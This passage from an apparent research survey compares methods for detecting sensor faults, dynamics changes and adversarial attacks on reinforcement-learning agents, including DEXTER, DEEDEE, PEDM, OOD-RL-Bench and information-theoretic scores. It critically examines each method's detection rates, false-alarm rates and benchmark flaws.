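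*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) sets its threshold with conformal prediction, which ranks each new score among held-out clean scores. If new clean scores come from the same source as the held-out ones, this limits the false positive rate even when the model is poor, but a poor model will miss more faults. *DEEDEE* (2025), which describes a detector without a dynamics model, criticizes the method for still needing a trained generative model and being sensitive to that model's errors.

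Agents that plan with a world model already have a predictor they can use for this check. *A Simple Way to Incorporate Novelty Detection in World Models* (2023) uses the mismatch between the model's predicted states and the observed ones as its novelty score. This removes the need for a separate model, but an attack that corrupts the world model could then mislead both the agent and its detector.

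## Time-series features, and which changes each detector catches or misses

A detector that predicts the next observation checks one transition at a time, so it can miss faults where each transition looks normal and only the pattern over ten or twenty steps is unusual. A detector can catch these faults by computing statistics such as the mean or spread over a short window of observations and comparing them with the same statistics from clean runs.

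### Sensory and semantic anomalies

Nasvytis and colleagues divide faults into sensory and semantic anomalies. A sensory anomaly changes what the agent observes but not the environment's dynamics, so it is an observation perturbation. A semantic anomaly changes the dynamics. The terms come from image classification, where a blurred photograph of a known animal is a sensory anomaly and a new species is a semantic one. One event can cause both, as when a hailstorm puts ice on a self-driving car's cameras and makes the road slippery.

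### Why correlated noise gets past a one-step predictor

Earlier benchmarks mostly added noise that was independent at every step, or made a fixed change such as stronger gravity. Real sensor faults often persist. A smudge on a lens, for example, distorts every frame in much the same way. Nasvytis and colleagues imitate this with autoregressive noise, in which each error carries over part of the previous one:

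$$n_t=\phi\,n_{t-1}+\epsilon_t.$$

Here $\epsilon_t$ is new random noise and $\phi$ is the share of the previous error that carries over, set to 0.95 in the illustrations. A second version instead carries over the error from two steps earlier, so neighbouring errors are unrelated.

Each agent trained with independent noise already present. At a random step of each test episode, the noise became correlated, but its overall size stayed the same. A detector therefore could not succeed just by detecting that noise had appeared.

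In the simplest test, the true state never changes, so the observation is pure noise. A predictor trained on independent noise learns to always predict the average, because the current reading gives no information about the next one. Its error is the next reading's distance from that average, which has the same distribution whether or not the noise is correlated. PEDM, the ensemble of dynamics models that scores each transition by its smallest prediction error, performed near chance, with an AUROC of 0.51 for one-step correlation and 0.50 for two-step.

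If the state moves, the predictor has to rely partly on the current reading, and correlated noise can then make its prediction errors smaller. With $\phi=0.95$, the noise in two consecutive readings typically differs by 0.32 standard deviations, compared with 1.41 for independent noise. A detector that raises an alarm only for large prediction errors would rank these faulty steps as more normal than clean ones.

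This may explain a strange result in Reacher, a simulated robot arm, where PEDM's AUROC was 0.81 to 0.87 for one-step correlation but about 0.50 for two-step correlation. Nasvytis and colleagues report the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so a score that fell during the fault also counts as a detection. However, a CUSUM version of PEDM raised alarms there after about 20 steps, and its published rule responds only to rising scores. It is therefore unclear whether the score rose or fell, and an engineer would need to know which, or use a two-sided alarm.

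A more direct approach is to test whether older observations help predict the next one. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, first uses a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict the next observation from the current observation and action. Two linear models then predict the forest's errors, one from the current step alone and one from the last three steps. The score is the fraction by which the longer history reduces the squared error.

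As the noise correlation increased, the score rose in only 7 of 16 combinations of environment and training method, mainly in walking and running tasks with many readings, and fell in 8. Mysore attributes the falls to the forest absorbing the noise signal in environments with few readings. That makes sense, because one-step autoregressive noise can be predicted from its latest value alone. If the noise dominates the true state, a longer history adds little to the current reading.

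### DEXTER

Nasvytis and colleagues designed DEXTER (Detection via Extraction of Time Series Representations) for correlated faults. It works as follows:

1. Cut the observations from clean runs into windows of ten steps, and treat each number in the observation as a separate series.
2. Compute 794 features for each series in each window. They include the minimum, the median, the number of peaks, the correlation between values a few steps apart, and measures of how the series oscillates.
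3. Fit one isolation forest per series to these features.
4. After deployment, compute the features of the last ten steps at every step, score each series with its forest, and average the scores.

An isolation forest splits the data at random values until each point stands alone, and it gives a high score to points that need few splits. Suppose a feature has the values 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 5.0. A random first split between 1.0 and 5.0 has a 92.5% chance of isolating the 5.0, while the other four values usually need several more splits. The forest can be trained without examples of faults, and because it uses a wide choice of features, nobody has to guess in advance what a fault will look like.

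DEXTER had the highest AUROC in both tests with a constant state, in 17 of 18 settings with correlated noise on the observations, and in 11 of 12 where the noise altered the state. It was much weaker in Reacher than in CartPole, especially with two-step correlation, where its AUROC on noisy observations was 0.60 to 0.63. Two statistical changepoint detectors did little better than PEDM overall. They are built to find a shift in the mean, and correlated noise has the same long-run mean as independent noise.

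With CUSUM added, DEXTER flagged noisy CartPole observations after 13 to 23 steps on average, compared with 79 to 199 for PEDM. These delays are uncertain because the published calibration procedure would allow false alarms in more than the targeted 1% of clean episodes, and the paper does not report the false-alarm rate in its tests.

### DEEDEE and its two statistics

In October 2025, *DEEDEE* presented a detector of the same name that keeps DEXTER's windows and isolation forests but replaces the 794 features with two. The first is the mean of the window. The second measures how similar the latest value $x_t$ is to the other values in a window of length $w$:

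$$k_t=s\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{\beta^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_t-x_{t-i})^2\Big),$$

where $s$ is a constant and $\beta$ sets how quickly similarity fades as the values move apart.

Neither statistic measures correlation over time, and the paper does not explain why they detect it. A short calculation suggests a reason. For ten independent noise values with a standard deviation of 1, the mean has a standard deviation of 0.32, and the sum of squared differences in the formula averages 18. With a one-step correlation of 0.95, the standard deviation of the mean rises to 0.92, and the average sum falls to about 3.9. Correlated values tend to lie close together and on the same side of zero, so both statistics change even though the noise is no larger.

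The table shows averages of the published AUROCs. The first two rows cover twelve settings in CartPole and Reacher, and each of the other rows covers five physical changes, such as a heavier body or a scaled action.

| Fault | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise on observations | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Correlated noise in the state | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Minor physical changes, Reacher | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
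| Severe physical changes, Reacher | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Minor physical changes, Pusher | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Severe physical changes, Pusher | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

DEEDEE beat DEXTER by 5 to 9 points on correlated noise and matched it or did slightly worse on physical changes. The table uses the DEXTER figures for Reacher from Nasvytis and colleagues because the later paper's higher values for a changed body mass are identical to those for Pusher, which looks like a copying error. The later paper also reports that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all twelve tests with noisy observations, but its table shows PEDM ahead in one, by 0.87 to 0.82.

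DEEDEE has a setting, $\beta$, that DEXTER lacks. The researchers tuned it on 100 extra episodes, more than twice the 45 they used for training. If those episodes contained faults, the comparison favours DEEDEE, because an engineer preparing for unknown faults would have no examples to tune on.

DEEDEE's speed advantage is clearer. Training on 45 episodes of Pusher took about 2.2 seconds for DEEDEE, 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. DEXTER is also slow while the agent runs. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, a November 2026 follow-up to OOD-RL-Bench, measured DEXTER at 4 milliseconds per step in its fastest environment and 117 in its slowest, which had 128 inputs. A controller that acts 50 times a second has only 20 milliseconds per step.

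### Nine changes to one lunar lander

OOD-RL-Bench, which Mittag and colleagues published in July 2026, compares several families of detector on the same faults. Its agent is a single DQN lander that averages about 230 points. Each detector learns from 30 clean episodes, then scores 20 faulty episodes for each of nine changes. The changes begin at step 166 of 500.

Four of the eight detectors have appeared in earlier sections: PEDM, an autoencoder, Mahalanobis distance from normal observations, and CUSUM. The time-series detector computes simple statistics over a moving window, much like DEXTER with fewer features. The density detector estimates how common an observation is in clean runs, without assuming a particular distribution shape. Ensemble disagreement measures how much several next-state predictions differ. Lyapunov divergence measures how quickly the current path separates from the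 most similar clean one.

The AUROCs below compare faulty steps with clean ones from the same part of an episode. The last two columns give the FPR per step at 95% TPR and the delay in steps. A delay of 334 means the detector never raised an alarm.

| Change from step 166 | Best detector | AUROC | FPR | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on all readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.1 |
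| Readings drop to zero at random | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled over time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.0 |
| Readings shift and spread out | Density | 0.997 | 0.006 | 0.0 |
| Every movement amplified | PEDM | 0.927 | 0.170 | 297.3 |
| Engine command sticks | Density | 0.919 | 0.509 | 45.3 |
| Amplification grows slowly | PEDM | 0.869 | 0.487 | 326.1 |
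| Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 0.846 | 322.8 |
| Movement amplified only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 0.876 | 334.0 |

The first four changes are easy to detect because they produce readings, or jumps between readings, that a flying lander could hardly generate. The density detector catches the stuck engine because the lander soon drifts into positions and speeds that are rare in clean runs. It would respond the same way to anything else that pushed the lander there. No detector can compare the policy's command with the action the engine performed, because the record doesn't include that action.

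Delayed readings are hard to detect because they are all delayed by the same amount, so the recorded sequence is still real flight data and each reading follows normally from the one before. Only the actions are mismatched, because each movement is recorded with a command given several steps after the one that caused it. If the two commands are the same, there is no mismatch to detect. The follow-up study supports this explanation. On the lander, the AUROC for delayed readings was 0.517 for a transition model without access to actions, 0.508 for DEXTER and 0.733 for PEDM.

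PEDM's AUROC of 0.636 on the main-engine fault is low partly because of the labels. Every step after 166 is labelled faulty, although the fault acts only when the main engine fires. If the engine fired on 30% of those steps, a detector that caught every firing and scored the other steps as normal would have an AUROC of only 0.65. The fault also changes the later flight path, so the highest achievable AUROC is probably above 0.65, but the low score does not show that PEDM missed most of the affected transitions.

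Detection depends on the size of the fault as well as its type. For its amplified-movement result, the benchmark multiplied each change in the lander's state by 2.2. With a factor of 1.3, PEDM's AUROC was 0.714, and with 1.15 it was 0.608.

### Scores that rise late in every episode

The ranking of detectors depends on which clean steps are used for comparison. A simple approach compares the steps after a fault with the steps before it in the same episode. But a useless detector whose score is just the step number would then get a perfect AUROC of 1.0, because every step after the fault has a higher number than every step before it.

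Mittag and colleagues check for this with a null baseline. They label the last two thirds of clean episodes as faulty and compute the AUROC as usual, which should give about 0.5. Lyapunov divergence reached 0.812, and five of the other detectors fell between 0.64 and 0.68. The density detector's AUROC was 0.376, which means its scores tended to fall as the episode went on, so the simple comparison would make it look worse than it is.

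Matched-time comparison uses clean scores from the same time steps, so the step-number detector has identical scores in both groups and an AUROC of 0.5. This comparison lowered the average AUROC of Lyapunov divergence from 0.901 to 0.539, but PEDM's only from 0.935 to 0.874.

A quicker correction is to subtract the null AUROC from the ordinary one and add 0.5. For Lyapunov divergence this gives 0.589, close to the matched-time result. For PEDM it gives less than 0.80, which is too low, because a detector's score can drift over time and still respond strongly to faults.

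Drift can still affect a matched-time comparison, because the scores from all 334 steps are pooled before ranking. A faulty step early in that period is therefore also compared with a clean step near the end. Suppose clean scores rise evenly from 0 to 1 over the period, and a fault adds 0.1 at every step. The faulty score is always higher than the clean score at the same step, yet the AUROC is only about 0.60.

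*Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) describes an older form of the same problem. Many recordings of machines end when the machine breaks, so a program that always labels the last point as the anomaly is very likely to be right.

Drift may also have inflated some of DEXTER's results, because Nasvytis and colleagues compared steps before and after the fault within each episode. In CartPole and Reacher, DEXTER's average AUROC was 0.74 for minor physical changes and 0.65 for severe ones. They suggest that DEXTER does worse than PEDM on severe changes because it needs time to fill its window, but this doesn't explain why it detects severe changes less well than minor ones. Its AUROC was also similar for all five types of minor change (0.71 to 0.76), as one would expect if its scores depended mostly on the time in the episode.

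In the follow-up study, DEXTER showed no significant drift on clean runs, though the six environments did not include CartPole or Reacher. But its advantage on small faults disappeared under matched-time comparison, where its AUROC at the weakest severity was 0.780, compared with 0.827 for PEDM.

The comparison method also affects how much a design choice appears to help. In an early trial with one policy and without matched times, adding the action to a transition model seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09. With matched times and ten policies in each environment, the gain was 0.01.

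### Good rankings and late alarms

A good AUROC does not guarantee an early alarm. The detector with the best average ranking in OOD-RL-Bench was also the slowest.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR at 95% TPR | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 0.378 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49.2 |
| Density | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 0.642 | 131.6 |
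| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.743 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 0.742 | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 0.806 | 145.5 |

PEDM's threshold was the highest score on held-out clean data. When a fault amplified every movement, most of PEDM's scores rose above the clean scores from the same period but stayed below the threshold, and PEDM took 297 steps on average to raise an alarm. The time-series detector, which had a lower threshold, took 27 steps on the same fault, and its AUROC of 0.899 was almost as good as PEDM's.

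PEDM detects faults much faster with a lower threshold. The follow-up study set the threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores and measured an average delay of 12.5 steps, though it used different environments and a different mix of faults. PEDM also raised false alarms on 4.9% of clean steps. If those alarms were independent, one would occur about every 20 steps even without a fault, so some of the fast detections were probably due to chance.

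Short detection delays can be misleading for the same reason. CUSUM raised an alarm soonest for the main-engine fault, after 146 steps on average, but its AUROC of 0.470 means it ranked faulty steps no higher than clean ones, so its alarms were probably unrelated to the fault.

The FPR at 95% TPR is the share of clean steps that a detector falsely flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of faulty steps. Over 334 clean steps, an FPR of 0.006 gives about 2 false alarms, 0.170 gives 57, and 0.846 gives 283. A detector with the last rate is barely more useful than one that flags every step. This measure is stricter than most operators need, because one early alarm is usually enough to stop a lander. For the stuck engine, the density detector has an FPR of 0.509 at 95% TPR, but at its ordinary threshold it raises an alarm after 45 steps.

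### What the comparison leaves out

These figures all come from one environment and one trained policy. The follow-up study tested fifteen detectors in six environments, with ten policies per environment. Its lander results, averaged over five severity levels, were mostly lower.

| Change, lunar lander | Best in OOD-RL-Bench | PEDM | Time-series features | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings shuffled over time | 0.999 | 0.932 | 0.940 | 0.886 |
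| Every movement amplified | 0.927 | 0.790 | 0.723 | 0.737 |
| Amplification grows slowly | 0.869 | 0.729 | 0.657 | 0.679 |
| Readings arrive late | 0.697 | 0.733 | 0.514 | 0.508 |

Only four changes could be tested fairly in all six environments: noise, dropout, shifted readings and stuck actuators. Three of these are among the easier changes to detect on the lander, so the high overall averages (0.917 for PEDM, 0.905 for DEXTER and 0.898 for time-series features) give little information about how well the detectors catch delays or altered dynamics. The researchers excluded delayed readings in four of the six environments before testing any detector, because a longer delay did not reliably produce a larger effect.

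Neither study includes an adversarial perturbation, and none of their detectors uses the policy's gradients, activations or action probabilities. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested their gradient scores on computed attacks in Atari games, but not on stuck engines or late readings. None of this work therefore shows whether a gradient score would detect a failing sensor, or whether time-series features would detect an attack that changes each reading by a thousandth.

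A fair test of such detectors on OOD-RL-Bench would need new runs, with the sensor faults applied while the lander is flying. The existing record includes every observation, so a detector with a copy of the policy could compute gradients from it. But for the five sensor faults, Mittag and colleagues altered the observations after a clean run and left the actions unchanged. A detector could catch many of these faults just by checking whether the policy would choose the recorded action for the recorded observation. In a real failure, the agent acts on the faulty reading, so this check would find no mismatch.

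## Identifying the kind of attack or change

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. If a sensor is broken, the agent should stop relying on it. If an actuator is worn, it needs repair. If the environment has changed, the hardware still works as before, but the policy needs retraining. If an attacker is tampering with the readings in transit, the operator has to cut off the attacker's access, because a new sensor's readings would be falsified too.

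A wrong diagnosis can make things worse. For example, Lin and colleagues' defence can do harm if it replaces accurate frames with predicted ones after the physics changes. Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, warn that confusing faults with attacks can lead to the wrong remedy and severe disruption.

The operator needs to know where a change occurred and whether someone caused it on purpose. Benchmarks usually sort changes by location alone. *RobustRLlib* (2026) puts sensor noise, bias, missing readings and bounded attacks in one category, observation shift. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates changes in the starting state, the transitions, the rewards and the observations, but an attacker could cause any of these.

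### Sensor noise and motor noise on a robot arm

A detector can try to locate a fault by measuring how strongly observations, actions and outcomes depend on each other. Mutual information is a measure of this:

$$MI(X;Y)=H(X)+H(Y)-H(X,Y).$$

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. The entropies in this definition measure uncertainty based on how often each value occurs over a stretch of recorded behaviour, unlike policy entropy, which is based on the action probabilities at a single observation.

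Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025), in *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a frozen PPO agent that moves a simulated robot arm to a target. They sorted the observations into 1,000 cells and the actions into 343. After 10,000 clean steps, they added random noise to either the observations or the actions and compared 2,000-step windows. The table gives the changes in mutual information, in bits.

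| Mutual information between | Noise on actions | Noise on observations |
|---|---|---|
| Observation and action | +0.003 | −0.058 |
| Action and next observation | −0.177 | −0.668 |
| Observation and action together, and next observation | −0.119 | −0.589 |
| Observation and next observation | −0.80 | −1.83 |

Reid and colleagues conclude that observation noise and action noise have distinct signatures, but most of the difference is in the size of the drop, which also depends on how severe the fault is. When they made the variance of the action noise ten times larger, the last measure fell by 1.32 bits instead of 0.80, closer to the drop under observation noise. The measure in the first row is a better candidate for telling the faults apart because action noise left it almost unchanged, but observation noise lowered it by only about 2% of its value at the end of training.

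The results come from one representative run, although Reid and colleagues saw similar patterns in four runs. They did not build a classifier, so there is no error rate. A window of 2,000 steps also covers about 500 attempts at the task, since the trained agent usually reached the target in about four steps.

### Bipredictability

The same group later combined these quantities into a single score. Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, define bipredictability as

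$$P=\frac{MI(S,A;S')}{H(S)+H(A)+H(S')},$$

where $S$ is the observation, $A$ the action and $S'$ the next observation. The numerator is the information that the observation and action together give about what follows, and the denominator is the total entropy of the three variables.

$P$ cannot exceed 0.5. The mutual information is at most $H(S')$ and at most $H(S)+H(A)$. These two limits add up to the denominator, so the smaller one is at most half the denominator.

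Two further quantities are meant to locate a fault:

$$H_f=H(S'\mid S,A),\qquad H_b=H(S,A\mid S').$$

The forward uncertainty $H_f$ is what remains unknown about the next observation once the current observation and action are known. The backward uncertainty $H_b$ is what remains unknown about the current observation and action once the next observation is known. Hafez and colleagues attribute a rise in $H_f$ to the environment and a rise in $H_b$ to the agent. They also track the difference, $\Delta H=H_f-H_b$.

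A program called the Information Digital Twin runs beside the agent and computes all four quantities from copies of its observations and actions. It needs no access to the network or the rewards. A planned stage would filter the agent's observations or dampen its actions after an alarm, but it is untested.

### A one-bit example

Suppose a light alternates between on and off at each step, and an agent that observes it can press a button that does nothing. The observation is 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off, so it has one bit of entropy and fully determines the next observation. If the agent never presses the button, the action has no entropy, and $P=1/(1+0+1)=1/2$. If the agent presses the button whenever the light is on, the action copies the observation and has one bit of entropy, so $P=1/(1+1+1)=1/3$.

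The next table adds faults to the agent that copies its observation. Each fault occurs independently at 10% of steps.

| Situation | $P$ | $H_f$ | $H_b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant action | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| Action copies the observation | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| Copying, but the light sometimes fails to switch | 0.177 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Copying, but the action is sometimes wrong | 0.333 | 0 | 0.469 |
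| Copying, but the sensor sometimes misreads the light | 0.107 | 0.680 | 0.680 |

Noise in the action raises only the backward uncertainty, as Hafez and colleagues would expect, though $P$ itself does not change. Noise in the transitions raises both uncertainties equally, so the result does not point to the environment. Sensor noise also raises both equally, and a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time produces exactly the same uncertainties as a light that fails to switch 18% of the time.

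Where an actuator fault shows up also depends on what the record contains. If it contains the policy's commands and a motor fails to carry them out, the outcome no longer follows from the recorded action. This raises $H_f$, just as a change in the environment would.

In this example, an agent that pressed the button at random would also have a $P$ of 1/3, because the action's entropy enters the denominator and lowers the score whether or not the agent responds to the light. This raises doubt about how Hafez and colleagues interpret the gap between an agent's $P$ and 0.5. They call it the informational cost of agency and attribute it to actions that depend on observations.

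### What the difference between the uncertainties measures

Each uncertainty is an entropy minus the same mutual information:

$$H_f=H(S')-MI(S,A;S'),\qquad H_b=H(S,A)-MI(S,A;S').$$

Subtracting one from the other cancels the mutual information and leaves

$$\Delta H=H(S')-H(S,A).$$

$\Delta H$ therefore does not measure how closely outcomes follow from observations and actions. In the one-bit example, $P$ falls from 0.333 when the light is reliable to 0.177 when it sometimes fails, but $\Delta H$ is zero in both cases.

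A further step, which is an independent derivation and not a result from the paper, makes this more specific. Within a window of a few hundred steps, the next observations are the same observations shifted by one step, so $H(S')$ is almost equal to $H(S)$. It follows that

$$\Delta H\approx H(S)-H(S,A)=-H(A\mid S).$$

So $\Delta H$ mostly measures how much the action varies for a given observation. The same approximation gives $H_b\approx H_f+H(A\mid S)$, so an environment change that raises $H_f$ raises $H_b$ by the same amount, unless the actions also become more predictable.

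Even the sign of $\Delta H$ is easy to misread. The trained agents in the group's experiments had an average $\Delta H$ of −0.56, which means that backward uncertainty is larger than forward uncertainty under the definition in *The Informational Cost of Agency*. That paper mistakenly says forward uncertainty is larger, but a companion paper, *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, 2026), interprets the sign correctly.

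### The HalfCheetah test

Hafez and colleagues tested the Information Digital Twin on 21 frozen agents in HalfCheetah, 11 trained with SAC and 10 with PPO. Each agent faced eight perturbations in separate runs, for a total of 168 runs. The perturbations were three levels of noise on the actions, two levels of noise on the observations, pushes of 5 and 10 newtons on the torso, and gravity raised by 10%. Each run lasted 50 episodes of 1,000 steps, and the perturbation began at episode 15.

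The researchers divided every variable into three ranges and grouped the variables by body part. They computed the scores over windows of 300 steps, starting a new window every 50 steps. The detector raised an alarm if any of its four quantities was more than three standard deviations from its mean in the clean episodes. They applied the same rule to the average reward.

| Signal | Trials detected | Median delay (windows) |
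|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 89.3% | 42 |
| $P$ | 73.2% | 74 |
| $H_f$ | 70.8% | 69 |
| $H_b$ | 69.6% | 75 |
| $\Delta H$ | 69.0% | 67 |
| Reward | 44.0% | 184 |

Windows start 50 steps apart, so the combined detector's delay of 42 windows is about 2,100 steps, or two episodes. The delay for reward is about nine episodes.

The headline comparison favours the detector because the detector has four chances to raise an alarm and reward has only one. Comparing $P$ alone with reward is fairer, and $P$ still detected the perturbation in many more trials. It is uncertain how many agents these rates cover. The companion paper reports that the group excluded five agents from the detection analysis because their rewards were unstable before the perturbation, yet it gives the same rates and still counts 21 agents.

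Each window also contains few steps relative to the number of possible combinations. If a leg accounts for six readings and three motors, and each is divided into three ranges, there are 729 possible observations and 27 possible actions. Together with the next observation, that makes about 14 million combinations, but a window contains only 300 steps. A regular gait visits few of these combinations, and Hafez and colleagues consider the estimates reliable. But if most combinations in a window occurred only once, the estimated mutual information would be high even if the next observation were unrelated to the observation and action before it.

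### Estimating the missing false-alarm rate

Hafez and colleagues report no false-positive test on clean runs held out from calibration. We can roughly estimate the false-positive rate from the design of the experiment if we assume that the scores are normally distributed and that windows with no shared steps are independent.

The perturbed part of a run contains about 119 windows that do not overlap. A normally distributed score is more than three standard deviations from its mean in 0.27% of windows, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a clean stretch of the same length is

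$$1-(1-0.0027)^{119}\approx 0.28$$

for one quantity. For four independent quantities it would be about 0.72. The four are not independent, since $\Delta H$ is just $H_f$ minus $H_b$, so under these assumptions the combined rate should lie somewhere between 28% and 72%. The real windows overlap, which gives the scores more chances to cross the threshold, and long tails would raise the rate further.

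An 89.3% detection rate is much less impressive if a clean run of the same length might raise an alarm half the time. If false alarms occurred at the estimated rates in every trial, whether or not the perturbation had an effect, real detections would account for 61% to 85% of trials for the combined detector and about 23% for reward. The combined detector would still have a clear advantage.

Hafez and colleagues measured a median delay of only 42 windows, which also suggests that many of the alarms were real. If all of them had been false, the median delay would have been about 250 windows, even with four independent quantities.

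The evidence that the method can identify the kind of fault is much weaker. The published detection rates are broken down by quantity but not by type of perturbation, so they do not show whether stronger gravity raised forward uncertainty or whether noisy actions raised backward uncertainty. Hafez and colleagues leave automatic attribution to future work, and none of their perturbations came from an attacker.

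### Naming the way a robot fails

*Tri-Info* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar measures to predict failures of robots that act on camera images and written instructions. It keeps three of eight candidate measures computed from the policy's hidden activations: the entropy of the actions, the mutual information between consecutive actions, and the mutual information between an action and the observations before and after it.

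In example runs, these measures changed in different ways when the robot failed in different ways:

- When the robot froze, the entropy of its actions collapsed.
- When it abandoned its goal and moved erratically, the entropy rose sharply and consecutive actions became less related.
- When it behaved as if it were holding an object that it had failed to grasp, its actions became less related to the observations around them.

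These categories describe symptoms and do not identify the cause, since a faulty camera, a worn motor or an attack could each make a robot move erratically. The detector outputs only a probability of failure, so a person has to work out the type of failure from the individual measures.

A finding by Yang and colleagues also casts doubt on the signatures that Reid and colleagues described. That diagnosis relies on the link between observation and action staying intact while the link between action and outcome weakens. Yang and colleagues measured both links, along with two other measures of how observations and actions are related, and found that all four had correlations of at least 0.95 with each other. If the measures nearly always rise and fall together, they give little information about where a fault lies. The comparison is indirect, because Yang and colleagues studied task failures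 and did not add noise to particular sensors or motors.

### Recognising an adversarial opponent

A classifier can learn to recognise an attack from examples of it. *Know Your Enemy* (Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion, 2023) trained one to recognise attacks by another player. The attackers came from *Adversarial Policies* (2019), which trained agents to beat a particular victim by moving in ways that confuse it. In the game, a simulated humanoid tries to kick a ball past a goalkeeper, and an adversarial goalkeeper often wins by contorting itself on the ground instead of defending the goal.

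Caulfield Curley and colleagues recorded 4,500 episodes against adversarial goalkeepers and 4,500 against normal ones, with three kickers and three goalkeepers of each kind. They trained classifiers on either the kicker's 384-number observations or the 128 activations they produce in its network. The best classifier reached about 71% accuracy from a single step. A recurrent network that read the whole episode reached about 98% with either input.

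Episode length may account for part of that 98%. The longer version of the study, *A Classification Based Approach to Identifying and Mitigating Adversarial Behaviours* (Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion, 2023), reports a median episode length of 272.5 steps against adversarial goalkeepers and 171.5 against normal ones. A network that reads complete episodes could use this difference to tell the two apart.

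A live version of the classifier can't use the episode's final length. It averages its last 35 predictions and makes a decision only when the average is close to one extreme. In the first tests, it recognised an adversarial goalkeeper about a third of the way through the episode. When the researchers built it into the kicker, the results per episode were as follows.

| Input | Goalkeeper | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
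|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Adversarial | 90.4% | 0% | 9.6% |
| Observations | Normal | 98.1% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Activations | Adversarial | 92.4% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Activations | Normal | 95.3% | 2.6% | 1.9% |

After recognising an adversary, the kicker replaced the goalkeeper's observed position with its starting position for the rest of the episode, and so ignored the goalkeeper's movements. This raised the kicker's average win rate from 55.3% to 72.1% with the classifier that used observations and to 72.5% with the one that used activations. Its lowest win rate in any pairing was 24.8% without the defence, 58.8% with observations and 63.2% with activations. Ignoring a normal goalkeeper would make the kicker play worse, so a low false-alarm rate matters here too.

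The study used the same three adversarial goalkeepers for training and testing, so its accuracy against a new attacker is unknown. It may well be lower, because in the earlier work, retraining the victim protected it against a particular adversary, but repeating the attack produced a new adversary that used different tactics, including physical interference.

Caulfield Curley and colleagues also retrained their classifiers with a third kind of opponent, a goalkeeper that moved at random. Both versions could still distinguish normal goalkeepers from the other two kinds, but they often confused random goalkeepers with adversarial ones. The version based on activations separated those two with only 68% accuracy. It had mostly learned to detect unusual behaviour, which alone does not show that an opponent is hostile. The researchers argue that random opponents are rare and that ignoring one would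 do little harm. That is reasonable in this game, but not for an operator who needs to know whether another robot is malfunctioning or attacking.

### Telling attack methods apart

Most attempts to identify the method behind an observation perturbation come from image classification. *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples* (2022) uses one network to extract the perturbation from an image and another to classify it as PGD, Carlini-Wagner or DeepFool. The researchers found that perturbations from the same method share a visible texture. They also tested the classifier on attacks computed against other victim networks, but only with the three methods used in training.

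A classifier trained on three methods has to assign a fourth to one of them unless it has an option for unknown attacks. Some methods may also be impossible to tell apart. *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023) points out that PGD and the Square attack, which does not use the victim's gradients, may produce indistinguishable perturbations under the same size limit. It suggests sorting attacks into families, with FGSM and PGD in the same one. Knowing the family might be enough for an operator who mainly wants to know whether the attacker has access to the network's weights, but PGD and the Square attack belong to different families, so they could still be confused.

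Detecting an unfamiliar attack is easier than naming it. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) trains a detector on one attack at a time and tests it on seven others. After training on FGSM images, the detector's macro-F1 score, which averages the F1 scores of the classes, was at least 94% on six of the other attacks, all closely related to FGSM. It was 84% on the seventh, TIPIM, which the paper compares to a physical perturbation. The detector can therefore recognise some attacks it has never seen, but its output does not identify which attack it has found.

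The detectors for reinforcement learning agents give only indirect clues about the kind of attack or change. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's second-order score caught FGSM more often than the elastic-net attack, and time-series features caught dropped readings far better than late ones. An engineer could run several detectors and infer the cause from which ones raise an alarm. But a mild fault that is usually easy to detect can set off the same alarms as a severe fault that is usually hard to detect, so this approach would need to be tested on faults and attacks of different strengths.

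### Separating attacks from faults

Control engineers have studied the difference between faults and attacks in systems with known equations. Roy and Dey consider a linear system in which the controller observes the full state. An unknown disturbance $\eta$ enters the system. If it comes from an attacker who has taken over the actuators, it must be a combination of the directions in which those actuators can push the system. If it comes from a physical fault, it must be a combination of the directions that engineers have identified for possible faults. The method estimates $\eta$ from the system's behaviour and computes

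$$M(\eta)=d_{\text{attack}}(\eta)-d_{\text{fault}}(\eta),$$

the distance from the nearest possible attack minus the distance from the nearest possible fault. A negative value indicates an attack and a positive one a fault.

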